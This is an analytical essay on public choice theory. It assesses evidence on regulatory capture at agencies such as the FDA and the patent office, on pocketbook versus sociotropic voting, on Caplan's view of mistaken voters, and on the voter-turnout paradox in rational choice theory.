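A regulator that resists the industry may still serve the public badly. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's book on the FDA, argues that approving a harmful drug can end an official's career, while keeping a useful one off the market attracts little notice. If so, officials who protect their reputations will be too cautious. Protecting a reputation is still self-interest, so Carpenter's account is evidence against the claim that agencies are captured, but not against public choice's broader assumption that officials act in their own interest.

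The FDA has also come under pressure to be less cautious. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of reviews, and the FDA has worked to deadlines. In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline for standard applications to ten months. Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, Harvard Magazine reported in 2008. The deadlines therefore seem to have done some harm, but patients as well as companies had wanted faster decisions, so speed alone is poor evidence of industry influence. In WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter attributes half a century of faster decisions partly to computers and additional staff.

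### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in the essay collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a standard for deciding whether an agency is captured. Someone who claims capture should first describe the public interest specifically enough that others could prove the description wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately acted to cause an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited from the policy is not enough.

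Much of the older evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged. The letter, which historians have often quoted as proof of capture, contains only a prediction by an interested party. A century later the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, public support or the many obstacles to changing any policy. They think the board that regulated airlines comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there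 they find proof that the industry caused the policy "elusive."

They also distinguish degrees of capture. Let B be the yearly benefit of a regulation, K its ordinary cost and C the loss that capture causes. Capture is weak if

B − K − C > 0,

because people are still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the total is negative. If a rule brings $100 million of benefits at a cost of $60 million, a loss of $25 million means weak capture and a loss of $55 million means strong capture. Abolishing the rule makes sense only in the second case. (This differs from the strong and weak theses about law, which concern how much law organised interests decide.) The labels can mislead, because they depend on the value of the rule as well as on the industry's power. An industry that took $300 million a year from a rule otherwise worth $500 million would count as having captured it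 only weakly.

In Stigler's theory, industries wanted regulation that kept out competitors. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, an industry gets an agency to drop rules, weaken them or stop enforcing them. Two federal banking agencies may have been captured this way in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. Carpenter and Moss suspect that corrosive capture is now much more common than the kind Stigler described. Where it is severe, deregulation would remove what protection is left, so the remedy is to replace the agency or its rules.

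### Radio, coal mines and offshore oil

In 1927 the new Federal Radio Commission decided not to widen the broadcast band. The economist Thomas Hazlett described this as a victory for existing stations that wanted to keep out rivals. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the historical record for the volume. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the volume, reports that they found Hazlett had relied heavily on one magazine. Engineers had feared interference from new channels, manufacturers had feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs had wanted to keep their own frequencies. The broadcasters were divided, and some of them were the strongest supporters of a wider band. So the commission hardly needed pressure from existing stations to decide as it did. Those stations may still have profited from the decision, but Hazlett was wrong to infer from this that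 they caused it.

Coal-mine safety is harder to judge. Congress tends to pass new safety laws after serious accidents, and critics say that mining companies control the Mine Safety and Health Administration between accidents. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that the agency's political appointees affected enforcement beyond any influence the industry had, and that inspectors became stricter after well-publicised disasters. They argue that lenient enforcement often reflects the policy of an elected pro-business government. This is evidence against the claim that the companies control the agency, but they may still have influenced enforcement by helping to elect that government. If so, appointing more independent inspectors would do little good.

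Investigators documented bribery, excessive gifts and improper relationships between oil companies and staff at the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. This misconduct suggests capture, but Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency put production first because voters and legislators wanted it to. It had broad public support when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to drilling. The misconduct cannot explain a policy that the agency had good political reasons to adopt anyway, but it might still explain careless inspections, which public support for drilling does not excuse.

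### Patent examiners and their future employers

Better evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many of its examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. A new patent attorney there can earn $160,000 a year, while an examiner with two years' experience typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical groups, so an examiner could not easily choose to review a favoured firm's strong applications.

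The table shows how much more often examiners who later joined law firms granted patents to certain applicants. The ranges come from different versions of the analysis in a 2024 revision of the paper.

| Firm that filed the application | Increase in the share granted |
|---|---|
| The firm that later hired the examiner | 8.5–11.9 percentage points |
| Another firm in the same postal district as the future employer | 4.2–7.5 percentage points |
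| A firm elsewhere in the same city | 1.0–3.4 percentage points |

The pattern suggests that examiners were lenient toward firms they might have wanted to work for, including some that never hired them. Examiners might instead have admired firms that submitted good applications and joined them for that reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at where examiners had studied, which was fixed before the examiners decided any applications. Those who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the agency were not. The leniency was also greater in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 per cent less often than comparable ones, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

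The effect on the whole patent system is small. Examiners who later joined law firms handled 7 per cent of the applications in the data, so even if all of those had received the largest estimated benefit, the overall share granted would have risen by only about 0.8 percentage points, from roughly 63 per cent. The study also doesn't quite meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Tabakovic and Wollmann have no evidence that the law firms asked for anything, and an examiner who hopes for a job may be lenient without being asked. That standard would thus exclude one of the best-documented biases in any agency, which seems a good reason to treat the requirement of intent more as a test of who is to blame than of whether policy is biased.

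Studies of bank supervisors have generally not found this. Two 2014 papers by Amit Seru, Francesco Trebbi and colleagues compared supervisors across states and over time, and found little sign that hopes of a bank job made them lenient. One found that more supervisors moved to private jobs when enforcement was strict. Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite research finding that law firms that defended companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, tended to hire the agency's tougher lawyers. An employer may take toughness as a sign of skill. Strict rules also make knowledge of them more valuable. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that companies appoint between 10 and 29 per cent more former regulators after a large tightening of the rules that apply to them.

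Counting people who change jobs therefore proves little, because a count cannot separate favours from expertise. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cites a count of 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff who planned to represent clients before the agency. The patent study separates favours from expertise by comparing the same examiner's treatment of different firms. Its result may not apply to banks, because a junior patent examiner decides alone with little supervision, which leaves more room for favours than an inspection by a team.

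Regulators can also favour an industry in attitude without favouring it in practice. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied Australian nursing-home inspectors in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992). They found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards and being reluctant to get tough were separate attitudes, and that these had only weak effects on how strictly inspectors enforced the rules. They concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on the type of person an agency employs.

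### Comments on proposed rules

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule for comment before adopting it. Businesses have the most reason to comment, as Olson would predict. Susan Webb Yackee studied comments on rules that the Department of Transportation proposed between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture where an industry took a sustained and disproportionate part in the process and consistently influenced the result, especially against the wishes of other political actors.

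Wallach objects that she could not distinguish improper influence from businesses "winning arguments legitimately." An airline may change a rule, for example, by correctly telling officials that a new part will not fit its planes. The political scientist Nolan McCarty makes a related point with a mathematical model. In a complicated field such as finance, an agency may need information that only the industry has. Rules that follow the industry's advice may then serve the public better than a ban or no regulation at all, even though the industry gains from being the only expert.

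Wallach reads Yackee as confident that she found capture, but Carpenter and Moss list her chapter among those suggesting that people diagnose capture too often. They may do so partly because she also found that state and local officials contributed constructively to the comment process and could counterbalance business. To settle whether she found capture, a researcher would have to judge the merits of the comments and check whether agencies accept weak arguments from businesses that they would reject from anyone else.

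### Is capture overstated?

Richard Posner doubted the economists' version of capture in 1974 and now also questions the term. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, says that capture implies a conflict in which companies defeat the agency that regulates them. A law that the legislature designed to protect an industry does not qualify, because the industry did not have to defeat the agency. This definition would exclude the sugar program and most of Stigler's own examples. According to Wallach, Posner also argues that agencies founded since about 1970 mostly regulate problems such as pollution across many industries. Companies usually want to weaken these agencies rather than use them against competitors, so Posner suggests retiring the term.

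Carpenter and Moss prefer a broader definition of capture, which covers legislatures as well as agencies, and weaker rules as well as protective ones. The broader definition is convenient, but Posner's distinction is useful for choosing remedies, because even an honest and independent agriculture department would have to run the sugar program as Congress wrote it.

Wallach thinks the volume applies its strict standard mostly to other people's claims of capture. His example is the chapter by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who praises the FDA for trying to regulate tobacco in the 1990s despite the industry's opposition. Every former chief counsel of the FDA thought the agency was exceeding its powers, and Wallach points out that people could agree with them without being under the industry's influence. In the 2000s Philip Morris, a leading cigarette maker, lobbied for FDA regulation. Wallach suspects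 it wanted to hinder new competitors, an explanation close to Stigler's original theory. He also warns that calling an agency captured lets a critic dismiss the other side's arguments without showing that the policy is bad.

Individual accusations of capture are often overstated, as with the 1927 radio decision, but that doesn't mean capture is rare. Moss and Carpenter write in their *Conclusion* to the volume that credible evidence of strong capture is hard to find and that they suspect it is uncommon. But even the airline board does not clearly meet their standard, so we should expect a lack of proven cases whether capture is rare or common. Their contributors also picked agencies that were interesting or notorious. Estimating how common capture is would take something like the random sample Baumgartner and colleagues used for lobbying, but drawn from agency decisions, including decisions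 not to act.

### Can safeguards prevent it?

Moss and Carpenter are more confident that governments can limit capture. They propose, among other things, giving consumers a paid or official representative. This addresses Olson's problem because consumers no longer have to organise before someone can speak for them. The evidence comes from insurance, which American states regulate and few customers understand well. Daniel Schwarcz compared programs that create a government office to speak for consumers with programs that give independent groups a formal role. He concluded that both work best when the representatives have a clear, shared purpose, real expertise and enough standing to be taken seriously. These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them covers only one field, and a program that meets them may have had sympathetic regulators to begin with.

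Elizabeth Magill argues that courts can help prevent capture because judges with lifetime appointments are harder to influence than regulators and can strike down decisions that lack a sound basis. The Supreme Court provided a similar check when it ruled against North Carolina's dentists. But a court can act only after someone with the legal right to sue brings a case, and companies can usually afford to sue more easily than consumers can. Courts are also less likely to review an agency's failure to act, and much corrosive capture would take that form. Magill therefore wants judges to hear cases from more kinds of plaintiffs and to review more failures to enforce the law. She bases her argument on how courts work and doesn't measure how much capture they have prevented.

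The White House checks agencies through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews the costs and benefits of major rules. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that no single industry can easily capture the office because it deals with all of them. They want it to examine agencies' inaction too, because it now mainly reviews rules that agencies want to issue. A review that can only stop or delay new rules may help an industry that opposes new rules. The office also answers to the president, so it offers little protection against the kind of pro-business government that Gordon and Hafer described.

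Theorists disagree about dividing an industry among several regulators. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that division makes secret deals harder because no single regulator has all the information. In McCarty's model, division could leave each regulator with less expertise and more dependent on the industry. Banks have also been able to choose the legal form that puts them under the least strict regulator, which is a practical argument against division unless the law prevents such choices.

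The evidence for publicity is somewhat better. Mine inspectors became stricter after disasters that made the news. In 1980, after newspapers and television covered Love Canal, a neighbourhood built on a chemical dump, Congress made the chemical industry help pay to clean up toxic waste. Alexander Dyck, David Moss and Luigi Zingales found that members of Congress in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns on an issue after a magazine exposed abuses related to it. But publicity is hard to build into an agency, and it tends to come after people have been hurt.

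Moss and Carpenter are optimistic about preventing capture mainly because some agencies resist industry better than others. Cuéllar contrasts three public health agencies, including the FDA, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, which has been much less independent. He gives much of the credit to the health agencies' scientific expertise. That may be right, but gun dealers also have strong allies in Congress and millions of customers who vote on gun policy, and hiring more scientists at the bureau would not change that. The difference between agencies is therefore weaker evidence that capture can be prevented than it first appears. The safeguards are still worth trying because several are cheap and would improve decisions even at agencies that are not captured. A fair test would introduce one safeguard at some agencies before others and compare their decisions.

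## Whether voters follow their own finances or the national economy

Publicity can restrain an agency only if voters react to what they learn, and how they react depends on what they want. According to the voter claim, they want what is good for their own finances. Political scientists call voting on that basis pocketbook voting. They contrast it with sociotropic voting, in which people judge a government by how the national economy seems to be doing. Either kind of voter might turn against the government in a recession, so researchers cannot tell from election results alone which kind is more common.

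### What American surveys found

Interviewers for the American national election surveys have long asked people whether they are better or worse off financially than a year earlier, whether business conditions in the country have improved, and which party would handle the economy better. Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, used such answers to study congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. People who had lost income or a job hardly turned against the president's party, contrary to what we would expect if people voted on their own finances. Judgments of the national economy, and especially of the parties' competence to manage it, predicted votes much better. *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), by the same two political scientists, develops the argument and also considers votes for president.

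The question about competence is a weak test because a person who intends to vote Republican will probably say that Republicans manage the economy better, so the answer may just reflect the intended vote. The question about business conditions has less of this problem, but supporters of the governing party may still rate the economy more favorably.

### Kramer's objection

The political scientist Gerald Kramer argued that these surveys could not detect pocketbook voting even if everyone practised it. He set out the case in *The Ecological Fallacy Revisited* (1981), which a journal published in 1983. The change in a voter's income has two parts. Government policy causes one part, g, and the other, e, comes from events such as a promotion, a retirement or an inheritance. In Kramer's model, voters hold the government responsible only for g:

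support for the government = a + β × g,

where a is how much the voter would favour the governing party anyway, and β is the strength of pocketbook voting. But a survey records only the total change, g + e.

In an invented example with four voters, β is 2. Policy raises every income by 2 per cent in a boom and lowers it by 3 per cent in a recession.

| Voter | a | Luck (e) | Income change in boom | Support in boom | Income change in recession | Support in recession |
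|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | +5% | +7% | 34 | +2% | 24 |
| Ben | 70 | +5% | +7% | 74 | +2% | 64 |
| Carla | 30 | −5% | −3% | 34 | −8% | 24 |
| David | 70 | −5% | −3% | 74 | −8% | 64 |

All four are pocketbook voters. Yet in a survey during the boom, support would average 54 both among the two whose incomes rose and among the two whose incomes fell. In a survey during the recession, it would average 44 in both pairs. A researcher using either survey alone would wrongly conclude that personal finances do not matter. Comparing the two elections gives the correct β of 2, because average income growth is 5 percentage points lower in the recession and support is 10 points lower.

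The survey result can be worse than zero. If Ben and David had been the lucky ones, people with rising incomes would have favoured the government simply because they already supported it. If Anna and Carla had been lucky, rising incomes would have seemed to turn people against it. Kramer worked through a more realistic case with a true β of 0.5, in which government policy causes a tenth of the variation in income changes. The survey estimate is then

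0.05 + 5r,

where r is the correlation between income changes and support for the governing party. Even if r only ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, the estimate can fall anywhere between −0.20 and 0.30. Kramer expected r to change from one election to the next, because recessions tended to hit poorer people harder, and they were more often Democrats. This would explain why survey estimates of pocketbook voting were small and unstable, and sometimes had the wrong sign.

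He also objected to the evidence for sociotropic voting. All voters in an election face the same national economy, so differences in how they rate it come from their perceptions. If supporters of the governing party see the economy more favourably, these perceptions will predict votes even if every voter is selfish. Comparing elections over time does not separate the two motives, because average incomes and the national economy rise and fall together.

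Kramer's first argument assumes that voters can tell which part of an income change the government caused, which is a lot to ask of people with little reason to study politics. If they instead blamed the government for every loss, surveys would be measuring the income change that affects their votes. The estimate in his example would then lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and surveys should have detected the effect fairly often. The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence against this cruder kind of pocketbook voting, though people's faulty memories of their incomes would hide some of the effect. Kramer thought Americans probably also cared about the general welfare, but he denied that anyone had yet shown it.

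### Swedish tax records

*Digging into the Pocketbook* (Healy, Persson and Snowberg, 2017) linked interviews from Sweden's 2010 election survey to tax records, so that people's answers could be checked against their actual incomes. The records covered the previous four years, when a centre-right coalition called the Alliance governed. The survey asked whether the national economy and the person's own finances had improved over the past 12 months, each on a five-point scale.

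They first repeated the usual analysis, then replaced each person's answer about their own finances with an answer predicted from the tax records. This keeps the part of the answer that reflects real income and removes much of the rest. The table shows how much more likely people were to vote for the Alliance for each step up the scale.

| Method | National economy | Own finances |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers alone | 18 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
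| Own finances predicted from tax records | 14 percentage points | 24 percentage points |

Swedes look as sociotropic as Americans when judged by survey answers alone, but when the tax records are used, their own finances matter at least as much as the national economy. Kramer was also right to suspect that partisanship affects how voters perceive the economy. Among people with similar incomes, Alliance voters rated the national economy about half a point higher than other voters did. The gap in how the two groups rated their own finances was roughly half as large.

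The figure of 24 points is probably too high. The prediction uses people's level of income as well as its recent change, and richer Swedes tend to vote for centre-right parties anyway. A second analysis holds income in 2006 constant and uses only later changes. A 10 per cent rise in household income during the Alliance's first year was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the chance of voting for it in 2010, or about 1 point after adjusting for how people had voted in 2006. The same rise in the final year was associated with an increase of only half a point. Household finances therefore seem to have a real but modest effect on how people vote.

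The Alliance made its main tax cut, which went mostly to workers on low and middle incomes, in its first year, before the worldwide recession. Healy and colleagues conclude that voters rewarded the government for the tax cut and mostly did not blame it for the recession. Kramer's model depends on voters making this distinction. But *Is Pocketbook Voting Sensitive to Policy?* points out that a study of one policy cannot show whether voters respond to policy or to any change in their income. The first year may have stood out for some other reason.

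An earlier Swedish study, *Selfish and Prospective* (Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara, 2008), found that some voters look ahead. The Social Democrats proposed cuts affecting parents of young children before the 1994 election and made the same group generous promises before the 1998 election. The study compared these parents with parents of older children, whom the reforms largely did not affect. Parents of young children responded to the party's promises but not to the later implementation of the reforms. Survey questions about only the past year's finances would not detect this behaviour.

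Recent American evidence suggests a similar but limited effect. Schaffner and Soler, in *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era*, used surveys from 2020 to 2024 and found that partisans mostly stayed loyal to their party's candidate unless they were suffering the most financially. *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?* compares counties within the same state between 2021 and 2024, and finds that falling real wages predicted Republican gains better than inflation did. But county data can't show whether individuals were responding to their own pay. People whose pay kept up with prices may have turned against the Democrats because their neighbours' pay did not.

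### Self-interest in opinions about policy

Self-interest also often matters less than economists assume when people form opinions on particular policies. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, studied unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to end racial segregation. Long-standing attitudes, such as liberal or conservative ideology and party loyalty, affected people's opinions and votes much more than a personal stake in the issue, which had very little effect. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) found the same pattern for health insurance and guaranteed jobs in surveys from 1972 to 2004.

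Smoking and property taxes are exceptions. In 1989 Donald Green and Ann Gerken reported that smokers were much more opposed than non-smokers to smoking restrictions and cigarette taxes. A 1991 study confirmed the result, according to *Self-Interest and Public Opinion Toward Smoking Restrictions and Cigarette Taxes*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. When Californians voted in 1978 to cap property taxes, homeowners supported the cap more strongly than renters did.

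According to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed this research and found that self-interest matters when a policy has clear and direct consequences for a person, especially through taxes. Smokers can easily tell what a cigarette tax will cost them, but hardly anyone knows what they pay because of a sugar quota. Voters' self-interest therefore does little to prevent the laws that organised groups find easiest to obtain.

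Sears and Funk counted as self-interest only a policy's short- to medium-term effects on a person's own material well-being. The psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban consider this much too narrow. In their 2014 book, they argue that people also have interests in their social status, their sex lives and their communities' rules, and that these interests help explain opinions on abortion, immigration and marijuana as well as income redistribution. In ProSocial World's *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self-Interest*, they call self-interest a "major determinant" of opinion, but not the only one.

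Part of the dispute is over whether to adjust for ideology when estimating the effects of self-interest. Suppose a woman loses her job, becomes more liberal because she now needs public help, and supports higher unemployment benefits. A researcher who adjusts for ideology will compare her with liberals who have jobs, find that they agree with her, and conclude that losing a job has no effect. But leaving ideology out can also mislead, because unemployed people may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with their interests. The economist Bryan Caplan takes the second problem more seriously. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, he says he would change his mind if adding ideology made little difference to the estimated effects of self-interest. That test would not settle the matter, because the estimates would also shrink if self-interest worked by changing people's ideology. Following the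 same people before and after they lose a job would be more informative.

A broader definition of self-interest also supports the claim about voters less than it appears to. If a religious person's opposition to abortion counts as self-interest because stricter sexual norms suit that person's way of life, almost any opinion would count. The voter in Downs's model asks which party will leave him better off, which is a narrower and more testable calculation.

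### Selfish reasons to watch the national economy

Sociotropic voters need not be altruists. Wikisum's *Kinder and Kiewiet* notes that the 1981 article was about what information people use, not what motivates them. A voter's income may have risen last year because of a one-time promotion, while rising national unemployment could threaten their job next year. A purely selfish voter might then vote against the government despite having done well under it.

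Healy and his co-authors suggest that selfish voters would most like to know how people like them are doing. A voter's own experience is only one case, and national conditions give some idea of the rest. Voting by the national economy, even when one's own finances have moved the other way, is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that voters are self-interested than it first appears. Research on policy opinions is better evidence because it concerns particular benefits and burdens. But even there, a person with good health insurance may want a national scheme out of self-interest, in case they lose their coverage.

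### Caplan's argument about mistaken voters

Caplan accepts that voters mostly want what is good for the country, but thinks this makes matters worse. In *The myth of the rational voter* (2007), he argues that the public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too pessimistic about the economy's past and future performance.

Ignorance alone might do little harm if voters' mistakes were random. Suppose 100 voters out of 1,000 understand a policy and vote for the better option, while the other 900 guess. The guesses split evenly, and the better option wins by 550 to 450. But if 60 per cent of the 900 share a mistaken belief that favours the worse option, the worse option wins by 540 to 460. Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) that voters' mistakes about economics are shared in this way, so they compound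 instead of cancelling out.

Caplan explains the errors with the same reasoning that Downs used for rational ignorance. A business owner who misjudges foreign trade loses money, but a voter who does so loses almost nothing and can therefore keep a comforting belief. Unlike Downs's voters, who know little, Caplan's are confidently wrong. In an earlier article, Caplan concluded that sociotropic voters with biased beliefs are more likely to cause severe political failures than selfish voters with accurate ones. For example, a selfish shopper who understood that import quotas raise prices would vote against them, but a public-spirited shopper who believed that imports make the country poorer would vote for them.

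Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey in which economists and the public answered the same questions. The two groups still disagreed after he adjusted for differences such as income and job security, so those differences don't fully explain the gap. The comparison works best on factual questions where economists have good evidence, such as whether a tariff raises prices. It works less well on whether a policy is desirable, because someone can understand that trade lowers prices and still care more about the towns that lose factories.

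If Caplan is right, a bad law is weaker evidence of capture, because voters may have wanted it. Stigler was sure that informed voters would have rejected the oil import quotas. The voters Caplan describes might have approved of them as a way to keep out foreign oil, without any help from the industry. Publicity should hurt a protected industry on Stigler's account, but on Caplan's it may bring in more voters who favour protection. Federal deregulation of airlines and trucking fits Stigler better, since public attention helped to bring it about. But those reforms promised lower prices, which please people whatever they think of markets. Import restrictions are a harder case, because their supporters can present them as protecting the country from foreigners.

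## Voter turnout and the charge that rational choice theory escapes refutation

Downs argues that voters stay ignorant, and Caplan that they keep comforting mistakes, because one vote almost never decides an election. By the same reasoning, a self-interested citizen should not vote at all, yet more than 150 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. Turnout became the best-known problem for rational choice theory, the family of theories, including public choice, that explain politics as the result of individuals pursuing their goals efficiently. It also led critics to make the broader charge that rational choice theorists adjust their theories to fit whatever happens, so that no evidence can count against the theories.

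### The calculus of voting

The standard formula comes from Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*. Earlier writers had concluded that voting is irrational because it usually costs more than the voter can expect to get back. Riker and Ordeshook found it paradoxical that a theory meant to explain political behaviour as rational should make the most basic political act irrational. In their version, a person votes if

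pB + D > C.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that one vote decides the election | 1 in 10 million |
| B | What the better party's victory is worth to the voter | $1,000 |
| C | The cost of voting, such as time and travel | $5 |
| D | The satisfaction of voting itself, such as having done one's duty | Unknown |

Without D, this citizen should stay home, because voting costs her 50,000 times its expected benefit, pB. She would break even only if her party's victory were worth $50 million to her, or if her chance of deciding the election were one in 200. Downs also derived rational ignorance from p × B, so one of his most successful predictions about voters rests on the same calculation as his least successful one, about turnout.

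Adding D solves the problem almost too easily. She will vote if her D is above $5, whatever she thinks of the parties. If researchers infer D only from behaviour, then everyone who voted must have had a high D and everyone who stayed home a low one. The formula would then fit a turnout of 5 per cent as well as one of 95 per cent. Ginsburg agrees with critics that it is a tautology to say people vote because they have a taste for voting.

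Ordeshook (2006), looking back on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, acknowledged that readers had asked whether D made voting rational only by definition. He said that he and Riker had mainly wanted to show that people respond sensibly to how competitive an election is, and he admitted that their data were weak. They had compared survey respondents with a similar sense of duty to see whether those who expected a close race or cared more about the result were more likely to vote. This tested a prediction that could have failed. But people who follow politics closely may be more likely both to vote and to call a race close, so the comparison is not strong evidence that closeness increases turnout.

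Other theorists tried to explain turnout without the duty term, D. If everyone else stayed home, one vote would decide the election, so some people should vote. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal modeled this as a game in 1983 and found that turnout could be substantial. In 1985 they showed that turnout collapses in a large electorate when voters are unsure of one another's costs of voting.

A more promising approach keeps the calculation but drops the assumption that voters are selfish. Suppose the better party would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, and our citizen values a dollar for a stranger at one cent of her own. B is then $300 million and pB is $30, which easily exceeds the cost of voting. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made an argument of this kind in 2007. Unlike an unmeasured D, it also predicts how people vote, because such a voter should care more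 about the national economy than about her own finances. The surveys on sociotropic voting give it some support. But it keeps voters rational only by giving up the self-interest that the voter claim needs.

### Four ways to avoid being wrong

Green and Shapiro (1994), in *Pathologies of rational choice theory*, examined the subjects on which the approach was supposed to have done best, including turnout, collective action and legislatures. They concluded that it had taught political scientists very little about how politics works. They blamed recurring faults of method, which they traced to the ambition to build a universal theory of politics.

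One fault was revising a theory after the fact to fit evidence that had contradicted it. Besides D, an example from the literature on turnout is "minimax regret", which John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed in 1974. Their voter ignores probabilities and avoids the outcome she would regret most, which is staying home and seeing her party lose by one vote. This explains why people vote even when p is tiny. However, someone who followed the same rule would never cross a road to buy a newspaper, because she might be hit by a car.

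Green and Shapiro also complained of predictions too vague to be proved wrong. Suppose three legislators rank three bills as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so the majority has no consistent preference and the result depends on the order of the votes. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings can rule out such inconsistency while meeting a few conditions that most people would want. Some theorists inferred that legislatures should keep switching from one policy to another. When Congress turned out to be fairly stable, others explained that committees and rules of procedure prevent this instability by controlling what comes to a vote. That may well be true, but unless someone specifies beforehand which legislatures should be unstable, either stability or instability can be counted as support for the theory.

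Researchers can also choose cases that are bound to fit the theory. Olson illustrated his theory of lobbies with unions and with doctors' and farmers' associations, which gave their members benefits besides political influence. Nearly every organisation gives its members something, even if only a magazine, so a researcher who starts from successful lobbies will nearly always find the private benefit that the theory requires. A fair test would also look for groups that organised without offering members much private benefit. Ginsburg points out that broad consumer and environmental groups became important political forces soon after Olson's book appeared.

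The last fault was to withdraw a theory from areas where it had done badly. An article on Econlib assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests as people do in private life, but it makes an exception for voters, on the grounds that one vote has no effect on the result and so a voter loses nothing by being altruistic. Green and Shapiro objected to arbitrary restrictions, and this one has a reason behind it. It is still a large concession, because it accepts that voters need not be selfish in the one political act that most people perform.

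### How far the charges reach capture theory

Green and Shapiro criticised rational choice in political science generally, but a fault in the theory of turnout is not necessarily a fault in the theory of regulation. Ginsburg notes that much of their criticism is aimed at the founding models of public choice, which deal with voting, Arrow's theorem and collective action. Capture theory depends heavily on collective action and hardly at all on turnout. For example, sugar growers can get their quotas whether their customers vote from duty, from habit or not at all.

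The way both sides argue is a more serious concern than the turnout model. Peltzman may have adjusted his theory after the fact when he attributed deregulation to shrinking rents, and opponents of capture theory do something similar when they attribute to ideology whatever their data cannot explain in a senator's votes. But the economic theory of regulation deals mostly with prices, wages and numbers of competitors, which are much easier to observe than a voter's sense of duty. Peltzman, its leading defender, conceded that trucking did not fit, so evidence can count against the theory even if some of its users treat it as irrefutable.

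### The critics' replies

The journal *Critical Review* devoted a double issue to the dispute in 1995, and Yale University Press republished the essays as *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996). Fiorina, one of the contributors, defended the turnout model by arguing that a theory may explain changes at the margin even if it cannot explain the total. An economist who cannot explain why people smoke can still predict that a higher tax will make them smoke less. The calculus of voting similarly predicts that turnout will fall when voting becomes harder and rise when an election is close.

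Later research supports the prediction that fewer people vote when voting takes more effort. Before California's 2003 recall election, Los Angeles County merged many of its polling places. Henry Brady and John McNulty found that turnout at the polls fell by about 3 percentage points among voters whose polling place had moved, while a rise in absentee voting offset just over 1 point of that drop. The evidence is mixed on whether people vote more when they expect a close race. In an American experiment before the 2010 elections for governor, Alan Gerber and others showed some voters polls that suggested a close race and other voters polls that did not. The polls changed how close people thought the race was but not whether they voted. But Leonardo Bursztyn and others found that close polls raised turnout in Swiss referendums, especially where local newspapers reported them.

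Fiorina's defence is sound in principle but supports the theory less than he hoped. Green and Shapiro wanted to credit a rational choice model only in proportion to the plausibility of the rival explanation it defeats. Almost any account of human behaviour predicts that a longer trip to the polls will put some people off. The distinctive part of the calculus is p, the voter's chance of being decisive, and the results on its effect disagree. Even the Swiss result need not mean that voters were estimating that chance, since a close race is also more exciting and more talked about.

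Fiorina also objected that by Green and Shapiro's standards hardly anyone in political science had made an empirical contribution. Another contributor thought the standards conflicted with practice in the most successful sciences. These objections have some merit, because scientists do revise their models when results surprise them, and would learn little otherwise. But a revision has to predict something new to count in a theory's favor. And if most research on politics also fails the test, that is a reason to be less confident in that research rather than more confident in rational choice.

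Levesque (2004), in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theories, A Mistaken Diagnosis?*, went further and denied that turnout is evidence against Downs at all. He argued that millions of people buy lottery tickets, and nobody thinks this disproves the calculation that a ticket loses money on average. He is right about the arithmetic, but his defence reduces the model to a description of what a person gains or loses by voting, so it no longer predicts what citizens will do. Public choice needs that prediction because its account of bad laws depends on how citizens behave. The defence therefore protects the theory from refutation but makes it useless for explaining law.

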